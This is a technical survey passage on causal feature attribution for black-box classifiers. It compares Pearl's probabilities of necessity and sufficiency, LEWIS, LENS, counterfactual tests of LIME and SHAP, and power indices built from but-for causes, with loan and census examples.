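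Let x be the supposed cause and y the outcome, with x′ and y′ for their absence, and let Y(x) be the value the outcome would take if somebody set the cause to x. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use these definitions:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y(x′) = y′ | x, y). Among cases with both the cause and the outcome, this is the share in which the outcome would not have happened without the cause.
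- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y(x) = y | x′, y′). Among cases with neither, this is the share in which adding the cause would have produced the outcome.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y(x) = y and Y(x′) = y′). This is the share of all cases in which the outcome follows the cause both ways.

In the loan example, let x be a low balance and y a rejection, and suppose we edit only the balance on the form. Half of all applicants have a low balance, and the model rejects all of them. Only those with a good credit score, 10% of all applicants, would have been approved with a high balance, so PN = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Every approved applicant would have been rejected with a low balance, so PS = 1. PNS is 0.5, because the balance determines the decision for the half of applicants who have a good credit score.

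Our applicant has a good credit score, so the low balance was certainly necessary for the rejection. The group's score of 0.2 averages a necessity of 1 for the fifth of rejected low-balance applicants with good credit scores and 0 for the rest. A regulator can use it to see what share of these rejections depended on the balance alone, but it badly understates the role of the balance in our applicant's case. Since the bank's program involves no chance, necessity is always 0 or 1 once every input is known, and it agrees with the but-for test.

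### When the data don't settle the answer

Anyone who can run the bank's program can calculate these probabilities exactly. For a real-world cause, even a perfect experiment may not determine them, as with the two versions of the first town.

Suppose chance alone decides who is exposed to a chemical, and half of the exposed people and half of the unexposed people fall ill. The chemical may affect nobody, in which case the probability of necessity (PN) is 0, or it may make half of the population ill and protect the other half, in which case PN is 1.

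Tian and Pearl therefore derive bounds, and show which assumptions narrow them to a single number. Exogeneity means that nothing confounds the cause and the outcome. Monotonicity means that the cause never prevents the outcome in anyone. If both hold,

PN = [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x),

which is 0 for the chemical. Without monotonicity, this formula gives only a lower bound. The bound is still useful in court: if exposure more than doubles the risk and nothing confounds the comparison, the probability of necessity must be above one half, which meets the "more probable than not" standard.

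Researchers can check exogeneity by comparing experimental data with ordinary records. They can test monotonicity only partially. If it holds, the overall rate of illness must lie between the rate when nobody is exposed and the rate when everybody is. In the example all three rates are 50%, so the data pass the test even if the chemical protects half of the population.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, add a third possible answer. If illness is truly random and no hidden factor influences it, PN equals P(y′ | x′), the chance of staying healthy without exposure, which is 0.5 for the chemical. The same data can therefore give a PN of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on assumptions about how the illness arises. When hidden confounders are possible and nothing else is assumed, allowing for true randomness does not change Tian and Pearl's bounds.

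A narrower group can bring the answer closer to the individual's, but it contains fewer people to learn from. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) tries to predict the bounds for small groups from larger ones.

### LEWIS

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) introduces LEWIS, an explanation system based on these probabilities and named after the philosopher David Lewis. LEWIS uses past inputs and decisions, together with a causal graph of the world, and can score a feature for the whole population, a chosen group, or one person.

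LEWIS takes approval as the outcome, which swaps the names of the two scores. The necessity of a low balance for rejection equals the sufficiency of a high balance for approval. In one of the paper's examples, the purpose of the loan has a sufficiency score of 28% for a rejected applicant, Maeve, meaning that a different purpose would have led to approval with that probability.

The scores have bounds if the graph and the data determine the effects of interventions. If the algorithm is also monotone, so that a better value never turns an approval into a rejection, LEWIS can calculate them exactly. For a whole population, the sufficiency of a better value x over a worse value x′ is

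[Σ_z P(approve | x, z) P(z | x′) − P(approve | x′)] / P(reject | x′),

where z stands for background features that could confound the comparison. The sum predicts the approval rate if people with the worse value had the better one instead.

In the first town, where balances affect credit scores, the balance has no background causes to adjust for. In the second, where credit scores affect balances, z is the credit score. Without a graph, LEWIS assumes that there is no confounding. The sufficiency of a high balance for approval is then:

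| Method | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Editing only the form | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LEWIS with the correct graph | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LEWIS without a graph | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the second town, the missing graph makes the score four times too high.

Scores for one person are less reliable. LEWIS defines them by conditioning on all of the person's other features, but its exact formula does not apply when the balance affects one of those features. In the first town, the balance affects the credit score. An analyst who conditions on the credit score anyway gets a score of 1 for our applicant, which is correct in only one of the town's two versions. Assuming monotonicity doesn't help, because it holds in both versions. A low balance always means rejection, so raising it can never lose anyone a loan.

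Galhotra and colleagues applied LEWIS to four real data sets, on credit, income, reoffending and drug use. They had no true scores for comparison, so they checked whether the results fitted earlier studies and common sense. For COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, they found that additional prior crimes were more likely to worsen Black defendants' scores than white defendants' scores.

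They had better evidence from 10,000 simulated credit records, for which they knew the equations. LEWIS's scores were close to the true ones. When they made the effect of age non-monotone, the error stayed under 5% as long as the probability that a supposed improvement would turn an approval into a rejection was below 0.25. For each of 1,000 rejected applicants, they also asked LEWIS for advice that would work with a probability of at least 0.9, and it found such advice at the lowest possible cost every time. These are good results, but LEWIS was using the correct causal graph.

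Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, tested how accurately necessity-and-sufficiency scores can be estimated when an algorithm has to learn the causal graph. They simulated data with seven features and compared the estimated scores with the true ones.

| Linear data | Average error | Rank correlation with true scores |
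|---|---|---|
| Non-Gaussian noise, no graph | 0.171 | 0.61 |
| Non-Gaussian noise, learned graph | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian noise, no graph | 0.191 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian noise, learned graph | 0.361 | 0.33 |

The algorithm in these rows, DirectLiNGAM, assumes non-Gaussian noise. It recovered the scores almost perfectly when the noise was non-Gaussian, but with Gaussian noise, using its graph gave worse results than using no graph. Other algorithms did well on the Gaussian data, but an analyst has to know which one to trust. For nonlinear data with Gaussian noise, no method's rank correlation exceeded 0.39. Takahashi and colleagues suspect this is because monotonicity does not hold for that data.

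They also used LEWIS to explain a model of the credit ratings that Shiga Bank in Japan gave 14,018 business customers. LEWIS ranked the type of industry as the most important feature, partly because they had assumed it affects all the others. Without a graph, a company's capital got a much lower score, which they say contradicts what is known about the field.

### Searching for minimal sufficient sets

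Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, look for sets of features instead of scoring one feature at a time. Their method, LENS, needs four things: the model, a "context" (a distribution of inputs to test on), a list of candidate factors, and an order of preference among them, such as fewer features first. For a factor c and an output y, they define

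PS = P(output is y | c holds), and PN = P(c holds | output is y).

LENS returns every factor whose PS reaches a threshold, unless a preferred factor also reaches it. It then reports the share of cases with output y that these factors cover.

To explain our applicant's rejection, LENS can take approved applications and replace some of their entries with our applicant's. Inserting the low balance always produces a rejection, and inserting the good credit score never does. The low balance is therefore the only minimal sufficient factor, and it accounts for all the rejections, so PS and PN are both 1. If LENS starts from random applications instead and tries every set of entries equally often, PS is still 1 but PN drops to 0.65, because some of those applications would have been rejected anyway.

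This PN is a different quantity from Pearl's. If the context is just the bank's records, it is the share of rejected applicants who have a low balance, 0.5 / 0.6 or about 0.83, and it involves no intervention. Watson and colleagues show that their framework can reproduce both of Pearl's probabilities if the context contains the right counterfactual cases. Pearl's necessity then becomes the sufficiency of the cause's absence for the opposite outcome. Watson and colleagues also want the framework to cover logical and purely statistical uses, so whether a LENS explanation is causal depends on the context the user chooses.

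"Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency" also proves that SHAP's value function is a sufficiency score in this sense. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in sufficiency when that feature is added to a set of other features. LENS instead reports the sufficient sets themselves.

LENS finds all the minimal factors if it knows the probabilities exactly. In experiments it did better than its competitors by its own criteria:

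- On 50 inputs from German credit records and 25 emails from a spam data set, its best sets of one to nine features were more sufficient than SHAP's top features. That is what one would expect, since SHAP does not try to find the most sufficient set.
- On 100 German inputs with a threshold of 0.9, its explanations always reached the threshold. Anchors, a rule-finding method from the inventors of LIME, missed it 14% of the time, although its default settings aim to fail at most 10% of the time.
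- On 50 people from the census income data, it found cheaper changes than DiCE did for the vast majority.

In another example, LENS used a causal model of the German credit data to advise a 23-year-old man whom the black-box model had rejected. The suggestion that required the least change was to be a year older, because age affects many other features. But the threshold in this example was 0, so the suggestion did not have to be likely to work.

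The main practical limit of LENS is that it examines every subset of features. The researchers reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, which still gives about a thousand subsets. Examining every subset would be impossible for some hospital records, which have 222 features.

### Are LIME's and SHAP's top features necessary?

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use the two ideas mainly to test other explanations. They begin with Halpern's definition of an actual cause, simplify it to but-for causes, and assume that changing one feature leaves the others alone. Then they ask DiCE, or the method of Wachter and colleagues, for a certain number of counterfactuals:

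- Necessity is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the method finds when it may change only the feature in question.
- Sufficiency is the share it finds when it may change everything, minus the share it finds when that feature must stay fixed.

One study tested the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for 200 people in each of three data sets. In the German credit data, the necessity of these features never exceeded 50% and was often below 30%. Sufficiency was close to 0 in both the German credit and census income data, because the decision could be reversed just as easily when the top feature was held fixed as when it could change.

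The exception was LendingClub, where one feature, the loan grade, summarizes much of the other information. LIME ranked it first for 98% of people and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual, but even the grade's sufficiency was below 20% when DiCE generated the counterfactuals.

They repeated the test on a neural network that predicts hospital admissions from 222 features. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of patients, this third feature was the severity level assigned by a nurse, which is plainly relevant. LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated.

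These results show that "most important" doesn't mean "would have changed the decision". They are weaker evidence that the rankings are wrong. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, with a few exceptions for LIME. The paper also compares single features with all the features outside the top three. In the German data that means one feature against 17, so the 17 unsurprisingly reversed nearly every decision. Sufficiency is also a very demanding standard when a search algorithm can change all the other features by any amount.

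The necessity score also depends on how many counterfactuals are requested. Only one change to the balance can get our applicant approved. If we request one counterfactual, the balance has a necessity of 1, but if we request two different ones, its necessity is 0.5, even though it is a but-for cause in both cases. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) has since applied the same scores to geoscience, where the number requested would matter just as much.

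The next table gives the low balance's scores for the rejection under the different definitions.

| How the scores are defined | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's probabilities, all applicants | 0.2 | 1 |
| Pearl's probabilities, applicants with a good credit score | 1 | 1 |
| LENS, compared with approved applicants | 1 | 1 |
| LENS, compared with random applicants | 0.65 | 1 |
| Generated counterfactuals, one requested | 1 | 1 |
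| Generated counterfactuals, two requested | 0.5 | 0.5 |

New definitions keep appearing, so the same necessity score may mean very different things in different papers. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) defines both probabilities for selected parts of a time series, and counts necessity only in cases where those parts alone preserve the prediction. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) scores whole regions of inputs.

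### Causes without weights

The three systems give different answers to the four questions.

| Question | LEWIS | LENS | Generated counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which causal system? | The world behind the inputs | Depends on the context | The model |
| What intervention? | Sets a feature and lets its effects spread | Usually swaps entries between applications | Changes one feature, or everything else |
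| How does it aggregate? | Takes the highest score over pairs of values | Lists sets, without weights | Counts the counterfactuals found |
| What has been proved? | The scores equal Pearl's probabilities, given the graph and monotonicity | It finds every minimal sufficient set, given exact probabilities | Nothing about the estimates |

LEWIS is the clearest counterexample to Viswanathan and Zick's claim, made in September 2021, that no earlier measure had a provably causal basis. All three papers appeared before that claim. Galhotra and colleagues define cause and prove under what conditions their formulas give the probabilities in that definition. They also prove that a feature scores zero if no causal path leads from it to the decision. The data may be unable to confirm the assumptions behind these proofs, but the assumptions are stated, so LEWIS still has a provably causal basis.

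Scores based on but-for causation also inherit its problems. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that rejects all women and checks credit only for men. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing only her gender or only her credit would not have helped, so neither was necessary, even though the bank rejected her for her gender and never checked her credit. In a version with random exceptions, they report that her credit and her gender are about equally responsible under Pearl's probabilities.

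The objection is good if we know how the bank works. But as in Suzy and Billy's case, we could not learn this from queries alone, because this bank's table of inputs and decisions has the same form as our bank's.

The revised 2023 claim, that no earlier measure takes an axiomatic approach to causal explanation, fits these examples better. Biradar and colleagues cite all three papers and say their own work differs by aggregating minimal causes instead of computing changes in probability. A bank might reject an applicant with a low credit score and a low balance, and approve the loan only if both changed. Each feature is then sufficient for the rejection, but neither is necessary. LEWIS can score the two features together, but none of the three papers derives each feature's share of the joint effect from axioms. The applicant may not care about the shares, because "both" is the more useful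 answer, but an analyst who has to rank 20 features by their part in hundreds of such combinations needs a rule for assigning them.

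## Indices built from but-for causes

Biradar and colleagues offer six rules for turning a long list of joint but-for causes of a single decision into one score per feature. The rules differ in how they weigh a feature that appears in many large causes against one that appears in a few small ones.

### From flipped decisions to a list of causes

The method needs a model f whose output is 0 or 1. For an input x, the value of a set S of features is

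v(S) = max over x′_S of |f(x′_S, x_R) − f(x)|,

where x′_S is any choice of new values for the features in S, and x_R are the remaining features at their original values. So v(S) is 1 if some change to the features in S flips the output, and 0 if no change does. A minimal cause is a set with value 1 that contains no smaller set with value 1, which makes it a but-for cause.

For our rejected applicant (C = 1, B = 0), v({C}) = 0 and v({B}) = 1, so the only minimal cause is {B}. If an applicant also has a low credit score, changing either feature alone does not flip the decision, and the only minimal cause is {C, B}.

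Because v takes a maximum instead of an average, v({B}) stays at 1 whatever balances other applicants have, unlike QII's score.

Biradar and colleagues prove that the features appearing in at least one but-for cause together form a necessary and sufficient condition for the outcome. They are necessary because changing them can flip the outcome, and sufficient because changing only the other features cannot. If it could, some of those other features would form a but-for cause and would already be in the set.

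The sufficiency half is the useful part of the result, since it justifies giving every other feature a score of zero. The result is otherwise modest, because the complete list of features also meets both conditions and the combined set can be larger than necessary. For example, when the credit score and the balance are both low, the low balance alone guarantees rejection, but the set contains both features.

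### Three ways to score a feature

Let M be the list of minimal causes, Mᵢ the causes that include feature i, and n the number of features. The first three indices use only this list:

- Responsibility: ρᵢ = 1 / (size of the smallest cause in Mᵢ)
- Holler-Packel: ηᵢ = |Mᵢ| / 2ⁿ⁻¹
- Deegan-Packel: φᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ 1/|S|, summed over the causes S in Mᵢ

A feature that belongs to no cause scores 0 on all three. Responsibility adapts a measure that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published in 2004. The other two come from research on voting power, where the features correspond to voters and a cause corresponds to a smallest group that can win a vote. The divisor 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of sets that contain a given feature, which is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

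Each index is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. Two axioms appear on every list: a feature in no cause scores zero, and relabelling the features doesn't change their scores. The others are:

| Index | What a score may depend on | What fixes the size of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The size of the feature's smallest cause, with smaller causes scoring at least as high | A feature that is a cause by itself scores 1, and a rule covers merged features |
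| Holler-Packel | The causes that include the feature, with more causes never lowering the score | The scores add up to the total number of places in all the causes, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹ |
| Deegan-Packel | The same as for Holler-Packel | The scores add up to the number of causes, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹ |

The rule for merged features limits the score that results when an analyst treats several features as one. The merged feature's score may not exceed the sum of its parts' scores, and it must equal that sum if the parts form a minimal cause and none of them belongs to a smaller minimal cause.

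The proof that the axioms allow only the Holler-Packel formula uses induction on the number of causes. If there is only one cause, its members are interchangeable and must share the total equally. If there are several, the score of a feature missing from at least one of them depends only on the causes that include it. Deleting the other causes therefore leaves its score unchanged, and the proof has already determined the scores for the shorter list. Any features that appear in every cause are interchangeable, so they split the rest of the total equally.

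The same argument works for Deegan-Packel with the other total, so choosing between the two indices means choosing a total. Each total is just the sum of its index's own scores. The theorems therefore help show what one accepts by using an index, but they give little reason to prefer one total to the other.

### Why the scores cannot always add up to 1

The scores do not add up to a fixed total, so a low balance cannot be called "40% responsible". Biradar and colleagues prove that no index can have a fixed total and also satisfy the Holler-Packel axioms on null features, relabelling and what a score depends on.

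Suppose a bank will reverse a rejection if and only if the applicant improves both their credit score and their balance. If the scores total 1, each feature gets ½. Now suppose the bank will also reverse the rejection if the applicant provides both a guarantor and collateral. The causes that include the credit score and the balance haven't changed, so each still gets ½. By the same reasoning, the guarantor and the collateral also get ½ each, which brings the total to 2.

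The problem remains for any total fixed without looking at the causes. An analyst can still divide the scores by their sum, but adding the guarantor route would then halve the credit score's share, even though the applicant could reverse the decision just as before.

### Counting larger sets

Researchers who built on the Deegan-Packel index point out a flaw in it, which is that a feature can score higher when it can't flip the decision alone than when it can. In one model, feature 1 can flip the decision alone, so the only cause containing it is {1} and its score (leaving out the divisor) is 1. In another, feature 1 can flip the decision only together with feature 2, 3 or 4, so the causes containing it are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} and its score is 3 × ½ = 1.5.

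This can also distort the ranking within one decision. If the causes are {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} and {2, 5}, feature 2 scores 1.5 and feature 1 scores 1. An applicant who used the ranking to decide what to look at first would wrongly start with feature 2.

Biradar and colleagues fix this by counting larger sets too. A feature is critical in a set if the set can flip the decision and could not do so without that feature. Feature 1 is critical in {1}, and also in {1, 3} and {1, 3, 4}, which the minimal causes leave out. Three indices use these sets:

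- Banzhaf: the share of all sets containing feature i in which i is critical.
- Johnston: the same, except that each set's credit is divided equally among its critical features.
- Shapley-Shubik: the sum of (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! over the sets S in which i is critical.

The Shapley-Shubik index is the Shapley value with v as the value function. If the features become changeable one at a time in random order, a feature's score is the probability that a flip first becomes possible when that feature becomes changeable. In the five-feature example, feature 1 scores 0.55 and feature 2 scores 0.30.

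The axioms give less support to these indices. The uniqueness theorems for Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik cover games in which a set can have any number as its value. The paper uses only games with the values 0 and 1, and by its own account no comparable result exists for those. Its theorem for Johnston also has to allow inputs that no actual model could produce. Shapley-Shubik scores always add up to 1 when a flip is possible, so by the impossibility result a feature's score must sometimes fall because of causes that don't involve that feature.

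### A loan with four features

The paper's own example is a bank that approves a loan if at least one of these rules holds:

- The applicant is under 20 and the loan is for education.
- The applicant is over 30, the loan is for real estate, and the credit score is above 700.
- The credit score is above 700 and the balance is above 300,000.
- The applicant is over 25 and the balance is above 1,000,000.

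A 22-year-old with a credit score of 0 and a balance of 50,000 asks for a real-estate loan and is rejected. Each rule fails on exactly two features, so the minimal causes are {Age, Purpose}, {Age, Credit}, {Bank, Credit} and {Age, Bank}.

The smallest cause that includes age has two members, so age's responsibility is ½. Age belongs to three causes, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ is 8, so its Holler-Packel score is 3/8 = 0.375. Each of those causes has two members and so contributes ½, which gives age a Deegan-Packel score of 1.5/8 = 0.1875.

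For Shapley-Shubik, Age is critical in all three pairs that include it. It is also critical in {Age, Purpose, Credit} and {Age, Purpose, Bank}, because neither {Purpose, Credit} nor {Purpose, Bank} can flip the decision. It isn't critical in {Age, Bank, Credit}, because Bank and Credit can flip the decision without it. With four features, sets of two and sets of three each have a weight of 1/12, so Age's score is 5/12, or 0.417.

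| Feature | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.417 | 0.625 | 0.4375 |
| Credit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| Bank | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| Purpose | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Age comes first or ties for first on every index, but its lead depends on the cause {Age, Purpose}, which works only if a 22-year-old becomes younger than 20. If we rule that out, the remaining causes treat Age, Bank and Credit identically, so all three tie on every index and Purpose drops to zero. The table is right about the bank's program, because we can test the program by entering a lower age in the form, but it overstates how much Age matters as an obstacle to this person getting a loan.

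Biradar and colleagues also compare this bank with one that uses only the first two rules, where the causes are {Age, Purpose} and {Age, Credit}. Age is in one fewer cause than before. Its Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel scores fall, its responsibility stays at 0.5, and its Shapley-Shubik score rises to 0.667. They report that its Banzhaf and Johnston scores also fall, to 0.375 and 0.25, but this is an arithmetic error. Age is critical in six of its eight sets, so its Banzhaf score rises to 0.75, and its Johnston score rises to 0.5.

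In the corrected numbers, the three indices that count only minimal causes don't raise Age's score when it loses one, which the paper considers the better behaviour when comparing models. The three that count larger sets do raise it, because no flip is now possible without changing Age. That seems an equally reasonable thing for a score to reflect.

For our applicant with a good credit score and a low balance, the six indices differ only because of a divisor. All six give the credit score 0. Responsibility, Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston give the balance 1, while Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel divide this to 0.5. Marginal SHAP gave the credit score +0.05. None of the six can give it a positive score, because a feature scores above zero on them exactly when it belongs to a but-for cause.

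### The indices on census data

The researchers compared the six indices on the Adult census data. They trained a decision tree of depth 5 on about 30,000 people, reaching about 84% accuracy, and computed every index exactly for 1,000 other people. They measured agreement between indices with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional to each other.

Twelve of the 15 pairs of indices had an average similarity above 0.9. The three exceptions all involved Holler-Packel, which had a similarity of 0.785 with Johnston and 0.802 with Shapley-Shubik. Shapley-Shubik had a similarity of 0.959 with responsibility and 0.953 with Deegan-Packel.

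This result counts against Viswanathan and Zick's original objection to the Shapley value, because using the Shapley value made little difference on this task once the value function was built from but-for causes. The experiment didn't include SHAP with its usual averages, so it can't show how much the value function matters, but it suggests that the aggregation rule matters less than the 2021 paper implied.

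Cosine similarity can be high even when two indices score features quite differently, though. In the four-feature loan example, responsibility gives all four features 0.5, while Shapley-Shubik gives Age five times as much as Purpose, yet their similarity is 0.90. A tree of depth 5 also uses few features for any one person, so most scores are zero on every index and the indices can differ less than they could in a large network.

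A second test checked whether the top-ranked features were necessary (changing them can flip the prediction) and sufficient (fixing them guarantees the prediction). The last column gives the share of people for whom any set of that size would have passed.

| Test | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf, Johnston | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature necessary | 98.0% | 30.5% | 87.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
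| Top 2 necessary | 99.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Top 3 sufficient | 80.4% | 40.3% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| Top 5 sufficient | 98.4% | 87.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No single feature or pair of features was sufficient. The Holler-Packel index did badly because it does not account for the size of a cause, so a feature that appears in many large causes can outrank one that flips the prediction by itself.

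The tests use the same value function, v, as the indices. A set of features is necessary if v gives it 1, and sufficient if v gives the remaining features 0. The results show that most of the rankings do what they are supposed to do, but not that v was the right thing to compute. A deletion test has the same limitation when it is used on a method that blacks out pixels. Responsibility's good results are also partly due to luck, since it often gives several features the same score, and the researchers broke ties by the order of the columns in the data.

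No ranking of features shows which changes work in combination, so someone who needs to know that is better off with the list of causes than with any score computed from it. In one case, the tree predicted a high income for a married, self-employed 49-year-old with capital gains of 15,024, and no single feature could flip the prediction. The indices that count larger sets ranked capital gains first and age second, because each belongs to three causes. But changing those two together doesn't flip the prediction, while changing age and type of employment does.

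### What the value function leaves out

The method covers only yes-or-no outputs. To apply it to a number, such as a credit limit or an interest rate, someone has to decide how big a difference counts as a changed output, and that threshold affects which inputs count as causes.

It also counts changes no matter how unlikely they are, such as the applicant getting younger. In the 2021 version, Viswanathan and Zick limited the value function's search to a "constraint set" of feasible changes, which would exclude, for example, raising one's bank balance by a billion dollars. They didn't specify how to choose the set, which they said varies between applications.

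The 2021 version also assumed a known causal model of the features, so changing the features in S changed everything they affect. The later version holds the other features fixed, which amounts to assuming that the features don't cause one another. Viswanathan and Zick had offered this as a fallback for when the causal model is unknown, and noted that the index then measures only the features' direct effects on the output.

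The two versions can disagree about our applicant. Suppose the applicant is the borrower from the first town, whose credit score falls when the balance rises. Raising the balance alone then fails, because the applicant would also have to keep the credit score up. The 2021 version therefore gives {C, B} as the only minimal cause and assigns each a responsibility of ½. The later version assigns 0 to C and 1 to B, whichever kind of borrower the applicant is, because it describes the model rather than the world. Anybody who can run the model can check its answer, which makes it far more usable, but its scores don't show what would happen if the applicant actually borrowed.

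The most serious practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Finding v(S) for one set means searching all the values its features could take, which is easy for a small decision tree and hard for a neural network. In the census experiment, the researchers chose which replacement values to try after examining the tree, which isn't possible with a black box. There are also 2ⁿ sets for n features. Even if finding v(S) took no computation, calculating the Holler-Packel, Deegan-Packel and Johnston indices exactly would be at least as hard as counting the solutions to some notoriously difficult problems. The same was already known for the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices.

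The researchers therefore propose sampling sets at random. They prove that (2/ε²) × ln(2n/δ) samples are enough to estimate all the Johnston, Deegan-Packel or Holler-Packel scores for n features to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. For 20 features, an error of 0.01 and a probability of 95%, this is about 134,000 sets.

This guarantee is much weaker than it seems for the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices. With 20 features, the divisor is 524,288, so even a feature that belongs to 5,000 causes has a Holler-Packel score below 0.01, and an estimate of zero would count as accurate. The Johnston index doesn't have this problem, because one small cause makes its members critical in a large share of all sets.

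Responsibility is even harder to estimate by sampling. A random subset of 20 features contains about ten of them, so the method will rarely draw a small cause, and it may give a feature that flips the decision on its own a much lower score than it should. Checking the 20 single features and 190 pairs directly would usually use the queries better.

### When Shapley values favour irrelevant features

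Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva criticised SHAP on related grounds, starting with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They work in formal explainability, which uses logic to prove statements about a model. Their "contrastive explanations" are but-for causes, and a feature is irrelevant if it belongs to none of them.

Marques-Silva and Huang's clearest small example is in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). A decision tree with four yes-or-no features outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone flips it. Changing feature 1 alone does not, and no combination of changes that flips the output needs it. Yet when all inputs are equally likely, feature 1, the only irrelevant feature, has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, at 0.172 compared with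 −0.120 for each of the others.

The explanation is the same as for our applicant's good credit score. The output can be 1 only if feature 1 is 0, so fixing feature 1 at 0 doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. This value counts in favour of an output that didn't occur. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the defence that readers can learn this from the opposite sign, because feature 1 plays no role in setting the output to 0 or in changing it.

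They then checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features, 65,534 in all, on each of its 16 inputs.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

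The paper emphasises the first column, but the second is closer to what a user would experience, and its figures are much less alarming below the top row. The result in the top row is also hardly a defect if one wants average effects. The stronger objection is that the order is wrong in a tenth of cases. The table does not establish how often this happens in practice, because most of these functions look nothing like a trained model.

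The version published in Communications of the ACM, *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives a more startling example. A college predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. The prediction is always 1 for honours students. For other students, it is 4 if they study arts and come from a rural home, 7 if they study arts and come from an urban home, and 0 if they don't study arts. An honours student from the city who studies sciences therefore gets a prediction of 1, and only honours status matters for that prediction. Yet honours status has a SHAP score of 0, while the urban home gets 0.083 and the field of study gets −0.5.

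The score for honours status is zero because, with these numbers, two effects cancel exactly. Being an honours student lowers the prediction compared with the average student, because the arts students pull the average up, but raises it compared with other science students, who would get 0. If 4 and 7 become 2 and 3, the score is 0.278.

In this example, SHAP treats the output as an amount and explains why it is 1 instead of the average, about 1.4, whereas Huang and Marques-Silva treat it as a label and ask why it is 1 instead of anything else. If SHAP is applied to the question "is the prediction 1?", honours status gets 0.5 and the other features get 0, as they should. The article gives two reasons why the scores mislead: they use class values, and they take account of every possible set of fixed features. The four-feature tree is better evidence because its output is already yes or no,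 so turning it into a yes-or-no question can't fix the scores.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that SHAP and logical relevance may measure different kinds of importance by arguing that a score of 0 for a feature of paramount importance would mislead people whatever meaning one gives the score. This is convincing about how people read the scores, but it doesn't show that the averages are meaningless. Someone who knew that the score compares one student with the average student could read the zero correctly, though few users of SHAP know this.

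### Keeping the Shapley value and changing what it divides

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". By 2026 Marques-Silva was promoting nuSHAP, a tool that keeps the Shapley value but replaces the averages. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes its value function, which is 1 if fixing the features in a set S guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which concerns responsibility for database query answers, also suggests alternatives derived from the Shapley value to remedy SHAP's problems.

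The exact nuSHAP scores are the same as the Shapley-Shubik scores of Biradar and colleagues. Fixing the features in S guarantees the output exactly when no change to the other features can flip it, so the two methods agree for the same reason as QII and marginal SHAP. Both give age a score of 0.417 in the four-feature loan example. A group that began by rejecting Shapley values and a group that preferred other indices therefore arrived at a common score, which supports the view that SHAP's problems come mainly from its value function.

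nuSHAP inherits the cost as well. Nobody has yet found a fast exact algorithm for its scores, even for the families of models where exact SHAP scores are easy to compute. In a July 2026 talk, Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, listed where finding even a single formal explanation stood in 2022: fast for decision trees, hard in theory but manageable for random forests, and impractical for neural networks. One way round this is to check a set of features only against a sample of inputs. That is fast, but the guarantee then covers only the sample.

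### Scoring the rules that guarantee a decision

The indices can also be applied to abductive explanations, which are minimal sets that guarantee an output, or irreducible rules. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) applies the responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices to these sets, with similar axioms. Jinqiang Yu and colleagues had independently arrived at the last two under other names, without the axioms.

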